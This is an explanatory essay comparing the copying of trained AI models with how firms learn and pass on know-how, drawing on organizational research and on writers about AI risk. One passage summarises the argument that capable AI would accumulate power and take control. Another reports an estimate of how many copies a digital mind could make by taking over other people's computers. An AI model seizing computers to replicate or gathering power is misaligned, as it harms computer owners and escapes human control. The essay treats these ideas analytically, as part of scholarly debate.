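# Copying trained AI models compared with how organizations learn and pass on know-how

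## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Know-how spreads very differently in trained AI models and in human organizations. A trained model is a large collection of numbers in computer files. Whoever has the files and enough computers can run a second copy that starts out with every skill of the first. In a company or government department, know-how is in people, written procedures and habits of working together, and somebody has to teach each new employee and each new site. Corporations and states come up often in arguments about advanced AI, because they already do things no single person could do and humanity has so far lived with them. Ease of copying is one reason people give for expecting AI to be different.

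Suppose an insurance firm is opening its hundredth local office. If it hires people, they spend months learning which claims deserve a second look, how the firm likes its letters written and who to call at head office. If it uses copies of an AI model instead, they handle claims on their first morning as well as the copies in the other ninety-nine offices did on theirs. But the copies start without local knowledge, for example that the cellars near the river flood most springs and that one local builder pads his estimates. New hires also lack this knowledge on their first day, but they will have it after three years. It is much less clear what the copies will have learned by then.

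### Weights, copies and learning on the job

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In training, software runs a huge number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so that later outputs improve. The first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). By the end, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about subjects such as grammar or tax law, but engineers did not write that knowledge in and cannot read it there as text.

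People use the word "model" loosely, which makes it unclear what copying one includes. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and over 80 policy and technical documents and found that many of them blur the boundary between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights, for most purposes) and its architecture, the plan for how its units connect. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By this definition, the insurer's customer records and standing instructions are not part of the model, so someone has to supply them separately when the model is copied.

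An instance, or copy, is one running duplicate of a model. A hundred instances can have identical weights while each works on its own task. An instance's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, such as its instructions, the customer's file and the conversation so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *You don't need long context* (2026) had windows of between 200,000 and a million tokens, or very roughly 150,000 to 750,000 English words. A model often does better at a task once its context window contains a few worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the weights, so the improvement is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves the text and feeds it back in.

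A model's weights are roughly like the knowledge a doctor has from medical school and years of practice, and its context window is like the patient's chart open on her desk. Unlike the doctor, who learns something from the chart, the model retains nothing from its context window after the session ends.

What the doctor does is called continual learning. For a model, it means making lasting improvements from experience after deployment (after the developer has put it to use), either in the weights or in a saved store of notes, without losing earlier abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers update deployed models by collecting feedback, training them further and connecting them to databases of recent facts. But there the developer does the learning and decides what goes into the next version. By default, the instance in the hundredth office does not get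 better at claims by handling them.

### Knowledge that people can't state, and knowledge that belongs to one place

Organizations hold a good deal of knowledge that they never write down in manuals. Two older ideas, one from philosophy and one from economics, give different reasons for this.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts. She may have no idea how she does it, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. Polanyi's explanation was that she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the small movements without focusing on them. If she turned her full attention to the movements, she would no longer be able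 to coordinate them.

Polanyi anticipated the objection that people teach each other to ride bicycles. He answered that, to the extent that a lesson works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, the pupil has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. He allowed that study can make some of a skill explicit. Filming a worker's movements may identify some of the acts involved and help in training, but the learner still has to find the knack of putting them together. Much professional work is like this. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but Polanyi thought the list useless to a student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside.

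The idea of local knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was arguing against central planning. He thought planners had treated scientific knowledge as if it were all knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described another kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty voyages of tramp steamers, cargo ships without a fixed route. The shipper knows that a certain ship with room in its hold is about to leave a certain port. This knowledge involves no general rule and is worthless a month later.

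Hayek doubted that a central authority could ever hold such knowledge, partly because sending facts upward as statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. A decision may depend on those differences. He also thought that economic problems arise only because things change, so whoever decides needs fresh facts, which the "man on the spot" has. He was writing about whole economies, but a firm's head office is arguably in a milder version of the same position, and he did remark on how much of a working life people spend learning particular jobs after their formal training.

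Local knowledge and tacit knowledge are different, but they are easy to confuse because head office has trouble obtaining either. A password is local, because it opens one system at one firm until someone changes it, but it isn't tacit, because it can be written down. Riding a bicycle is a tacit skill that works in any town. Plenty of valuable know-how is both local and tacit, such as a claims handler's ability to hear that something is wrong when one particular garage calls.

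The two kinds of knowledge pose different problems for a copied model. The password fits in one line of the context window, but somebody has to think to supply it. A skill that nobody can state can't be written there, but if training has put it into the weights, every copy has it without anyone having to explain it. Copying therefore gets around Polanyi's difficulty for skills the model already has, but it doesn't help with Hayek's.

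### Grace's argument about corporations

The reason to compare an AI model with a firm comes largely from a challenge by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out what she took to be the standard argument that AI more capable than any human would lead to catastrophe, then lists the gaps she saw in it. The standard argument is roughly that such systems will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is useful to the people who build them. It holds that these goals will probably be bad by human standards, because nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals and many goals that look useful in the short run are disastrous in the long run. It concludes that systems that capable would take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating power and resources over time.

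Grace then rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In this version, corporations pursue goals, such as maximizing revenue, that are not humanity's, and nobody has a procedure for giving them better ones. They can also do far more than any individual, so they can be expected to gather power until people lose control. Hardly anyone believes that, so Grace concluded that the argument "proves too much". She conceded that a couple of pieces don't carry over to corporations, but she didn't think the argument depended on them.

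Grace anticipated the replies that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, or that corporations may not be smart enough or pursue their goals coherently enough. She responded that any of these may be true, but that whoever makes the case about AI must then state the difference as a premise, so that the case applies to AI and not to corporations. This does not show that AI is safe, and she did not claim it did. Overall, she thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

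One reply, the essay *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, accepts the comparison but objects to the choice of corporations. It points out that the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, so the comparison should be with them. This correction is fair, and it makes the record of human organizations look less reassuring. But it changes little about copying, because a government body such as a tax authority also has to train its recruits.

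In a part of her essay that bears more directly on copying, Grace argues that human power comes from what people inherit from others, rather than from individual cleverness. She is disputing a common argument in introductions to AI risk, that humans rule the planet because they are clever, so something cleverer would rule humans. She writes that a single human-level mind without that inheritance gets "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." To illustrate, she imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because other people shared and saved up their discoveries before he was born, and because he has far better means of coordinating with others.

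This is a thought experiment and not a measurement, but the broad point is hard to deny. It leads Grace to ask whether AI systems would inherit humanity's accumulated knowledge. Much of it is on the internet, but people also take over habits and customs, learn directly from one another, and receive objects with knowledge built into them. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from its builders' thinking even if it is not written down anywhere the owner could read it. Grace expects that AI systems could draw on these sources too if people gave them the same opportunities. Her best guess is that they would be better than humans both at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating.

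She also warns against mistaking what a society does for what a person does. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and adding John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician, did not remove the need for most of that work. We should not expect a single AI somewhat smarter than a human to match the whole project. This is a good argument about one AI, but it is weaker when somebody can run a hundred thousand copies of the model.

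### Copying as a candidate for the difference

Grace did not consider copying in her passage on corporations, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already included it in his well-known list of ten advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts reprints the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom calls this advantage duplicability. One can quickly make as many faithful copies of software as the hardware will hold, whereas a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has since sketched entire automated firms based on this idea.

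Bostrom listed speed separately, which is useful because copying can help even when a model is no faster than a person. He put the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second, against some two billion cycles for a processor. But a model that took as long over a claim as a human clerk does could still staff the hundredth office from the first morning. Copying adds numbers, and numbers help only with work that divides into parts. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* makes this point and adds that a crowd generally needs more communication than one fast mind does. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that a company can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, yet no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. The coffee example also shows that firms already reproduce themselves, though doing so takes money and effort.

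Copies might also share goals. Bostrom described a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the conflicting aims that trouble human groups. Identical weights don't guarantee a common goal, at least in the immediate task, since an insurer and a claimant could each use a copy of the same model against the other. People can also share a purpose without being copies, as soldiers in a disciplined army do to a fair degree.

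People most often confuse copying with what Bostrom called memory sharing. He imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each has everything any of them learned in the previous hour. This would give them a great advantage over any firm or state, but it involves much more than duplicating a file. Bostrom noted that direct transfer of memories needs a standard format, which not every pair of machine minds would share.

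A new copy has what training put into the weights, plus whatever someone places in its context window. Alice also had ability, but she lacked inherited knowledge that other people kept adding to. So it matters a lot whether copies learn on the job and retain what they learn after the session ends. If they don't, the hundredth office will handle claims on its tenth anniversary much as it did on opening day, apart from changes due to new versions from the developer, while the human staff of a rival across the street will have ten years of experience in the town.

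The other condition is that someone can combine what separate copies learn. If the copies in each office learn from their own customers, the firm ends up with a hundred different specialists. It then has to move know-how between offices, a familiar problem for firms whose best practice lies in the habits of long-serving staff. Merging, which means combining what separately trained copies have learned into one model, would solve this if it worked well. What the office by the river learned about flooded cellars in spring could then be used by the other ninety-nine before the next heavy rain.

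## What copying a trained model transfers, and what it costs

A technician can staff the insurer's hundredth office with AI by copying the file of weights to a data centre that has free chips. Software there loads the weights into the chips' memory, arranges them according to the model's architecture and begins to accept requests. Each new task opens a session whose context window contains only the instructions and documents the firm supplies. The new instance can do everything the original can. If the original can tell from the wording of a letter that a claimant is leaving something out, so can the copy, even if nobody has managed to write down how. One loaded set of weights can also serve many sessions at once, so an extra instance sometimes needs only spare capacity on chips that are already running.

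Four things stay behind:

- The current session. If the original is halfway through a disputed claim, the copy knows nothing of the dispute until somebody saves the text and passes it on.
- Access rights. The copy can't open the customer database until an administrator gives it an account.
- Working relationships. The local garages have never dealt with it and have no reason yet to trust it.
- Facts about the new site, including the cellars that flood in spring.

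In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) drew a similar line for "uploads", human minds scanned and run as software. He imagined a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied, and assumed for simplicity that the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy starts from scratch. But the lawyer's copy would at least remember the job and the spouse. A copied AI model starts with less, because it doesn't remember even the original's last session.

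### The cost of one more copy

Let F be the cost of training, N the number of copies and c the cost of running one copy for a year. Each copy costs F/N + c in its first year. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on further training to make a general model an expert on industrial insurance. That training costs $1,000 per copy if there are 100,000 copies, but $1 million per copy if there are only 100, which is enough for an insurer to train many people.

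The firm has to pay to train each person. If training one recruit to the same standard costs 100,000 dollars (an invented figure), a hundred recruits cost 10 million dollars and 100,000 recruits cost 10 billion. On these numbers, training the model costs less than training people once there are more than 1,000 copies. A textbook or lecture spreads some of the cost of teaching over many students, but each student still has to spend time learning, and when one resigns the firm has to train a replacement.

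Employers also rely on a much longer education that they mostly don't pay for. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala noted that a person typically needs two or even three decades before doing productive work. He cited an estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to eighteen.

The saving per copy shrinks as N grows. Going from 100,000 copies to a million saves only another 900 dollars a copy. By then c is probably most of the cost, and making more copies doesn't reduce it. Copying makes general skill very cheap per worker because many copies can use it, so an expert grasp of industrial insurance might be worth 100 million dollars of training. For facts about one river town, N is the number of copies working in that town, which may be two, so local knowledge stays about as expensive as it was.

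### Copied lawyers and copied companies

Hanson worked out much of this economics in 1994. He wrote that copies of an upload could start work at once, without raising or training. Uploads might sell their labour for well above the cost of one more copy, as firms do with software, to recover a large initial training cost. A family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep the price up. Without such control over prices, copying would continue until wages fell to the lowest that any capable upload would accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. According to Sotala, copying would stop when wages reached the cost of maintaining the hardware, which is c in the formula. Hanson later told Gizmodo that people "must be trained individually", whereas one could train a single digital lawyer and make a billion copies.

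In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Nick Bostrom (2000) applied the point to artificial intelligence in general. He wrote that once somebody has built the first artificial mind, another costs close to nothing apart from the hardware. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) added that it might be more efficient to put the available computing power into one large mind than into many copies, a qualification that later retellings tend to drop.

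Both men also considered whether organizations already have these advantages. Bostrom thought that corporations and the scientific community are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects, and noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Sotala was answering a writer named Bach, who had argued that companies, churches and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would only give them more of what they have. Sotala replied that an organization can add people to do more at once but cannot copy them, that it becomes less efficient as it grows, and that small interest groups inside it can take over its goals. His reply is close to the premise Grace asked for, which would state how AI differs from corporations.

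Hanson's argument only partly applies to present models, however. His uploads are people, so they learn from experience. If one of them worked in the river office for ten years, a copy made at the end would remember the river claims from that time. A model that did the same work would have none of those claims in its weights unless somebody had trained it further in the meantime. Hanson could therefore take continual learning for granted, but anyone who applies his reasoning to today's AI has to argue for it separately.

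Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, extends the idea of copying workers to copying companies. It concerns future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel gave it only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He imagines Google with a million engineers, each the equal of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of the most admired people in the field, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." The firm could also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects, much like Hanson's "team families."

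Patel expects copying to change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't supervise 200,000 employees himself. Copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation. Patel thinks this would remove the problem of employees who pursue their own goals or lack the judgment to see what matters. That seems too optimistic, since copies with different tasks and information can still work against each other. He also concedes in a footnote that the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know no more than they do now.

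One of Patel's points fits the cost formula well. A firm that can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to train them more deeply than it would ever train a person, including in every system and codebase it uses. Knowledge of Google's code is local to Google, but training it in would be worthwhile if a million copies worked there. How much local knowledge an AI firm could train in would therefore depend on how many of its copies needed the same piece. Patel also expects a central AI to absorb what its copies learn, but that requires merging as well as copying.

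### Why companies don't clone themselves

Patel relies on Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* for the contrast with human firms. Branwen begins by noting that some companies stay much more efficient than their competitors for long periods, and asks why the best ones don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another.

Branwen answers that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that companies have only the first two. They differ from one another, and bankruptcy removes some of them. But while a bacterium divides into nearly identical cells, a company that spins off a division may get something quite unlike itself. Companies consist of people, Branwen writes, and there is no "corporate DNA" to copy. A company may not even reproduce itself from one decade to the next, which would explain why so many become sluggish with age.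 Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), observing that much of a corporation's personality comes from its key officers, who cannot divide like cells.

Branwen is right that nobody knows how to copy an excellent company on demand, but he overstates the case a little. The coffee chains are a partial exception, though they mostly reproduce work that somebody has been able to write down. He also judges, without giving figures, that the average company is hardly more efficient than one of fifty years ago, new technology aside.

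If AI workers and managers made up the whole company, copying would supply the replication that Branwen finds missing, but not variation. The market could select among a thousand identical firms only by luck until someone altered some of them or they began to differ through experience.

### Copies need chips

Bostrom and Sotala both made a large exception for hardware. A copy of the weights needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs, and if the chips are already busy, a new instance only takes capacity from the others. Patel writes that one more copy of a great engineer would cost "pennies", but he also writes that an AI worker's cost is the computing power it consumes, and that Google might sensibly spend 100 billion dollars a year on running its AI chief executive. These statements are compatible if the pennies cover only duplicating the file, not running the model.

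Sotala estimated that a digital mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by taking over other people's computers. He assumed that it was no better at hacking than the best criminals of 2012, that home computers had become a hundred times more powerful, and that each mind needed ten trillion calculations a second. If each mind needed a thousand times as much computing power, it could make only 12 copies. The number of copies depends on how much computing power is available and how much each copy needs, so a company with an excellent model and few chips may have a smaller workforce than a rival with a mediocre model and many chips.

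The need to find and train people limits how fast human firms can grow. A firm staffed by copies of an AI model could grow overnight if chips were for sale, but it would have to bid for them against every other firm trying to do the same.

### Copies share blind spots

A hundred people handling claims tend to overlook different things, so one often catches what another missed. Copies of a trained model are much less useful for checking each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) analyses two checkers who judge the same claims. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, the chance that both accept the same one is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ measures how far their errors coincide, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

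If each checker misses 10% of false claims, two independent checkers will both miss 1% of them. Two exact duplicates that always answer alike will both miss 10%, so the second check catches nothing the first one missed. Real copies usually do a bit better, because a model's word choice is partly random and two instances may have different instructions.

Using a different company's model as the second checker helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, reading each model's verdicts from both its internal activity and its written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose slightly. They also cite a finding that a panel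 of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from the same developer agree more on their errors. Two closely related versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

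People also share errors, but apparently less than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The gap is large, though its size is uncertain because the human figures come from other studies with different questions. Copies of one model would presumably make even more similar errors than these three different models did.

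Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had one instance of a model write code and four other instances of the same model review it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, over five rounds. The reviews were useful, and the overall rate of security flaws fell by up to half. But some particular flaws became more common in the code that the reviewers approved for use, because the writer kept introducing them and the reviewers grew more confident and less willing to change their scores. The problem persisted when Ganesh and colleagues repeated every run ten times with different random choices, and when they mixed models from different developers.

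Some evidence suggests that different instructions can make copies more useful together. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had groups of up to 16 instances answer test questions by majority vote. Adding identical instances stopped helping at about four. Eight instances of one model with different assigned roles did as well as 16 without roles, and two instances that differed in both role and underlying model did better than the 16. These were small models, with seven or eight billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

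*ANet Patu-1* (2026) describes a related test in which five instances of a strong model all proposed the same kind of design, with one central coordinator. Instances of a much cheaper model, each told to reason from a different academic discipline, outperformed the strong instances once there were about three of the cheaper ones. But the strong instances had only a generic brief, so the result may reflect the difference in briefing as much as the number of distinct viewpoints.

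Yang and colleagues measured average accuracy, whereas Ganesh and colleagues looked for particular flaws that survived, so their results don't conflict. Copies with different roles can raise the average and still all miss the same thing. For the insurer, a fraud that works on the copy in one office will probably work in all hundred, and a gang that discovers it can use it everywhere on the same afternoon. But the developer can correct the fault once and send the new weights to every office, while a human firm would have to retrain its staff office by office.

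In 1994, Hanson thought that a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage in creative trades because their thinking would be less diverse. He also thought that standardized workers might do especially well in a trade like contract law, where clients value a known reputation. Claims handling is probably closer to contract law, except when it involves detecting fraud.

### More labour, but at first no more knowledge

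Copying a trained model adds labour, but at the moment of copying it adds no new knowledge. A hundred copies can read a hundred files in the time one copy takes to read one, but if they all read the same file, they are unlikely to find much more in it than a few would. A new employee from another insurer may be slower than the copies for months, but she brings knowledge the firm didn't have, such as how her last employer caught a ring of staged car accidents.

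Copies can produce new knowledge by working on different things. In 2026 about 950 instances of Anthropic's Claude did so when they divided up a search through DNA databases. Hanson noted that two identical minds begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ, and that his uploads would become different workers within a year. Copies of a model at first differ only in their context windows. After a wet spring, the instance in the river office may have a context full of flood reports and builders' estimates, and it may handle the next flooded cellar better than any other copy. If the firm then starts a copy for office 101 from the original weights file, the new copy won't have that context.

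## How organizations learn, pass on and lose know-how

If the insurer staffs office 101 with people, they won't know what the river office has learned either. Someone in the river office has to notice that her experience is worth passing on and put it into a form that strangers can use, and they then have to adopt it. Firms do manage this, sometimes very quickly. Researchers have measured this transfer in car plants, pizza shops and an aircraft factory, and in the best case a new group of workers did as well as the old one from the start.

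*Organizational learning research* (Argote, 2011) defines organizational learning as a change in an organization's knowledge that comes with experience. Individuals do most of the learning, but Argote adds that their knowledge has to be stored where colleagues can use it even after they leave, such as in tools, routines or a group's shared sense of who knows what. If a claims handler works out that a local builder pads his estimates, the firm learns this when she adds it to the office checklist, but not if she keeps it to herself.

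### Routines as an organization's memory

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm stores most of its working knowledge in routines, which are regular ways of working that continue even as the firm's members change. For example, when an insurer receives a large claim, a junior handler checks the policy and passes the file to a senior colleague, who decides whether to send a surveyor. The surveyor's report then goes to a payments clerk. Nobody needs to know the whole procedure, because each person knows one part of it and recognizes the signal to begin.

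This helps explain how a firm can outlast its staff. When the payments clerk retires, her replacement learns the job partly from the manual and partly from colleagues, who send files in a certain order and complain if they don't come back. So the manual contains only part of the routine. Nelson and Winter thought that organizations remember largely by doing. A procedure that nobody has carried out for ten years may be hard to revive, even if the manual still exists.

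They also compared routines to genes, because routines persist and give a firm its character. This comparison and Branwen's remark that companies have no DNA to copy can both be largely right, though they seem to conflict. Routines persist inside the firm where they developed because the same colleagues, forms and machines keep prompting people to follow them, but a new site has none of those prompts at first.

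### Learning in a car plant

Some of the best evidence on where a firm's knowledge is stored comes from a car assembly plant. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses a year of records on nearly 200,000 cars, covering several hundred operations on each. Software at the plant collected some of these records directly from the tools, including how tightly a wrench had turned a bolt. The timing was useful because even experienced workers were making a new product in a new way. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and replaced individual jobs with teams whose members rotated through related tasks.

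When production began in earnest in mid-August, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Levitt and colleagues give the eight-week fall as more than 80% in their introduction but 70% in their results. The 70% figure matches a drop from 70 to 20.

They fitted the usual learning-curve formula, S = A × E^β, where S is defects per car, E is the number of cars built so far, and A and β are constants estimated from the records. They found β to be about −0.3, which means that each doubling of experience cut defects by about 19% and a tenfold increase halved them. Gains come quickly at first because doubling a small total doesn't take long. The plant's total output grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks, and the formula predicts that defects would fall by 75%.

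Levitt and colleagues also found that, after accounting for the number of cars built, quality got very slightly worse as the weeks passed, so time alone doesn't explain the fall in defects. Inspectors separately examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, and their scores improved by about 70% too, so it's unlikely that workers had just become lazier about reporting problems. The most serious faults declined fastest, which suggests that somebody was choosing what to fix.

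### The second shift

Seven weeks after the first shift started, the company added a second one, whose workers had spent a week watching the first shift at the stations they would take over. From the outset, the second shift had fewer defects per car than the first shift was having at the same time, and its rate remained 5 to 10% lower on average over the year. If the plant's know-how had been mostly in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started at about 70 defects per car.

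According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, the second shift was probably less experienced, because senior workers choose their shift before others do, and most prefer the first. The result therefore wasn't due to the company assigning its best workers to the evening.

Syverson's explanation is that seven weeks of fixes were already part of the line when the second shift arrived. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations, and workers wrote any problems on their team's whiteboard. Managers visited each team about every two weeks, and together they decided which problems to fix and how. They might move the tools at a workstation or change the order of the operations. If the wrong bolts have been moved out of reach, for example, a new worker doesn't need to know that people used to grab them by mistake.

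Other evidence from the plant supports this. Early in the year, a fifth of the stations produced roughly 90% of the defects, and stations with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other, although different people worked there. This suggests that the stations themselves caused the defects, though Levitt and colleagues note that faulty parts could produce the same pattern. Quality also dropped very little when many workers were absent, for example when the deer-hunting season opened. A larger drop would be expected if the knowledge was in the workers. Keeping absences at the level of the plant's better weeks would have lowered average defects by only about 1%.

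The test of absences is weaker than it looks because team members rotated through one another's tasks and could cover for a missing colleague. It shows that the plant could do without any particular worker for a day, but it doesn't show that the plant could have replaced them all at once. Another possible explanation for the second shift's success is that the first shift taught it everything in that one week. Levitt and colleagues can't completely rule this out, but they reply that workers would have had to pass on several months of learning in a week, and that even perfect teaching should have made the second shift equal to the first, not better. In the published version, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) conclude that workers were important in gathering the knowledge but did not retain most of it.

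*An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) examines how much knowledge a truck plant carried forward when it went from one shift to two, and how much passed between the shifts once both were running. Levitt and colleagues describe the result as similar to their own from a car plant, with learning transferring across shifts and apparently residing in the organization more than in its line workers. The car plant's result was therefore probably not due to chance, but both factories had assembly lines that managers could physically rearrange. An insurance office has fewer such things to change. The nearest equivalent may be a question on a claim form about whether the house has a cellar, which makes a new handler think about flooding even if she has never seen a flood.

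### When the product changes

The plant's knowledge turned out to be quite narrow. Seventeen weeks into production, when defects on the first version of the car had fallen by 85%, the plant introduced a second version on the same platform. The same people were working in the same building, but the second version started with far more defects than the first then had, and took four weeks to catch up. A third version never caught up, and over the last 12 weeks of the year it averaged about 16 defects per car, while the other two averaged about 8.

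The launches also raised defects in work the plant already did well. Defects on the first version rose by almost 30% while the third was starting up, probably because the people who solved problems had moved to the new car. Starting the second shift had a similar effect, probably because teaching the newcomers took time from other work. First-shift defects were about 15% higher during the three weeks in which the newcomers built up to full output.

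Knowledge sometimes moves between products. In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) followed an overseas factory making high-technology components for an American-owned firm for about ten years. The factory made five successive generations of its main product. It was more productive when making several generations at once, partly because it could quickly apply what it learned from older generations to newer ones. They found no significant transfer between the main product and the factory's other products, which were very different. Making many special variations for individual buyers lowered productivity.

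Similarly, what the insurer's river office learns about flooded cellars may help it with flooded shops, but probably not with stolen cars.

### Why good practice is slow to move between sites

The second shift inherited the first shift's improvements because it used the same line in the same building. A second plant five hundred miles away would have had to identify those improvements and reproduce them. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studies transfers of this kind, in which one part of a company tries to adopt something that another part does better. Szulanski calls the difficulty of doing this "stickiness".

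Companies have a lot to gain from transferring practices between their units. Szulanski often found one unit of a company to be twice as productive as a comparable unit, and some gaps were as large as ten to one. Yet General Motors had great trouble moving manufacturing practices between its divisions. Lewis Platt, a former head of Hewlett-Packard, remarked that the company would do much better if it only knew what it knew, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business magazine.

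Szulanski divided a transfer into four stages, each with its own difficulties. Suppose the insurer's river office settles flood claims in half the usual time. In the first stage, initiation, someone at head office must notice the difference, work out what the river office does and judge whether it would suit other offices. This stage alone can take months. In the second, implementation, people from the river office explain the practice to a coastal office and perhaps adapt it. The third stage, ramp-up, begins when the coastal office starts using the practice. The office will probably do badly at first, and it has a fairly short time to fix unexpected problems before people settle into bad habits or give up. In the last stage, integration, the practice becomes routine, unless the staff use some early difficulty as an excuse to go back to the old way.

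Firms can rarely use cost to measure how hard a transfer was, because they don't know what the same transfer would have cost if it had gone smoothly. Szulanski instead looked at how many problems people couldn't handle routinely and had to improvise solutions for, since a smooth transfer gives people nothing they think is worth talking about.

He collected 271 observations of 122 transfers in eight companies and compared the difficulties with a list of possible causes. Many managers blamed motivation. A successful unit may not want to give up its advantage, and the receiving unit may resent being told what to do by outsiders. These things happen, but Szulanski found that other barriers mattered more:

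- The receiving unit lacked absorptive capacity, meaning that it didn't already know enough to recognize the value of the new knowledge and put it to use.
- The practice suffered from causal ambiguity, which means that nobody could say exactly why it worked.
- The two units had an arduous relationship, so the many small exchanges that a transfer requires were difficult.

Polanyi's medical student faces all three. She can't follow what an experienced doctor points out until she has seen enough patients, and the doctor can't fully explain how he knows. So she has to keep coming back with questions, and she'll learn less if they don't get on.

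Motivation still matters. Knowledge at Wharton's account of the research lists it, along with doubts about the source's reliability, as a significant barrier in the first three stages. But keen recipients sometimes made the ramp-up worse by turning down outside help or modifying the practice unnecessarily. If the main obstacle is that people don't know enough to learn the practice, training will help more than a bonus for sharing knowledge. Some firms have since tried using AI systems to spread the practice of their most skilled workers.

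The evidence comes from participants' reports on transfers that had started, so it provides little information about good practices that nobody noticed. Because Szulanski's study was observational, poor relations may sometimes have been a result of a difficult transfer rather than its cause.

Two of these barriers look quite different for copies of an AI model. A copy has the same absorptive capacity as the original because it has the same weights, and the two have no history of quarrels. Causal ambiguity is harder to escape. If the river instance handles flood claims well because of a few of the hundreds of notes in its context window, and nobody knows which ones, the firm has the same problem it had with people. It can copy the whole context window, but most of that will be about a different town.

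### Copying a practice exactly

In a 2004 article, *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers*, Robert Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice made it harder to transfer between countries. Managers usually want to adapt a practice to local conditions before moving it to a new site, which seems sensible given Hayek's argument that the man on the spot knows those conditions best.

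Causal ambiguity is a plausible reason. If nobody knows exactly why a practice works, nobody can be sure which parts are safe to change. Suppose the coastal office drops the river office's morning meeting because it looks like a waste of time, and then settles claims no faster than before. The coastal office can't tell whether the meeting was essential, whether it has misunderstood another part of the practice, or whether the practice just doesn't suit the coast. An office that copies everything can at least compare itself with the original step by step to look for differences.

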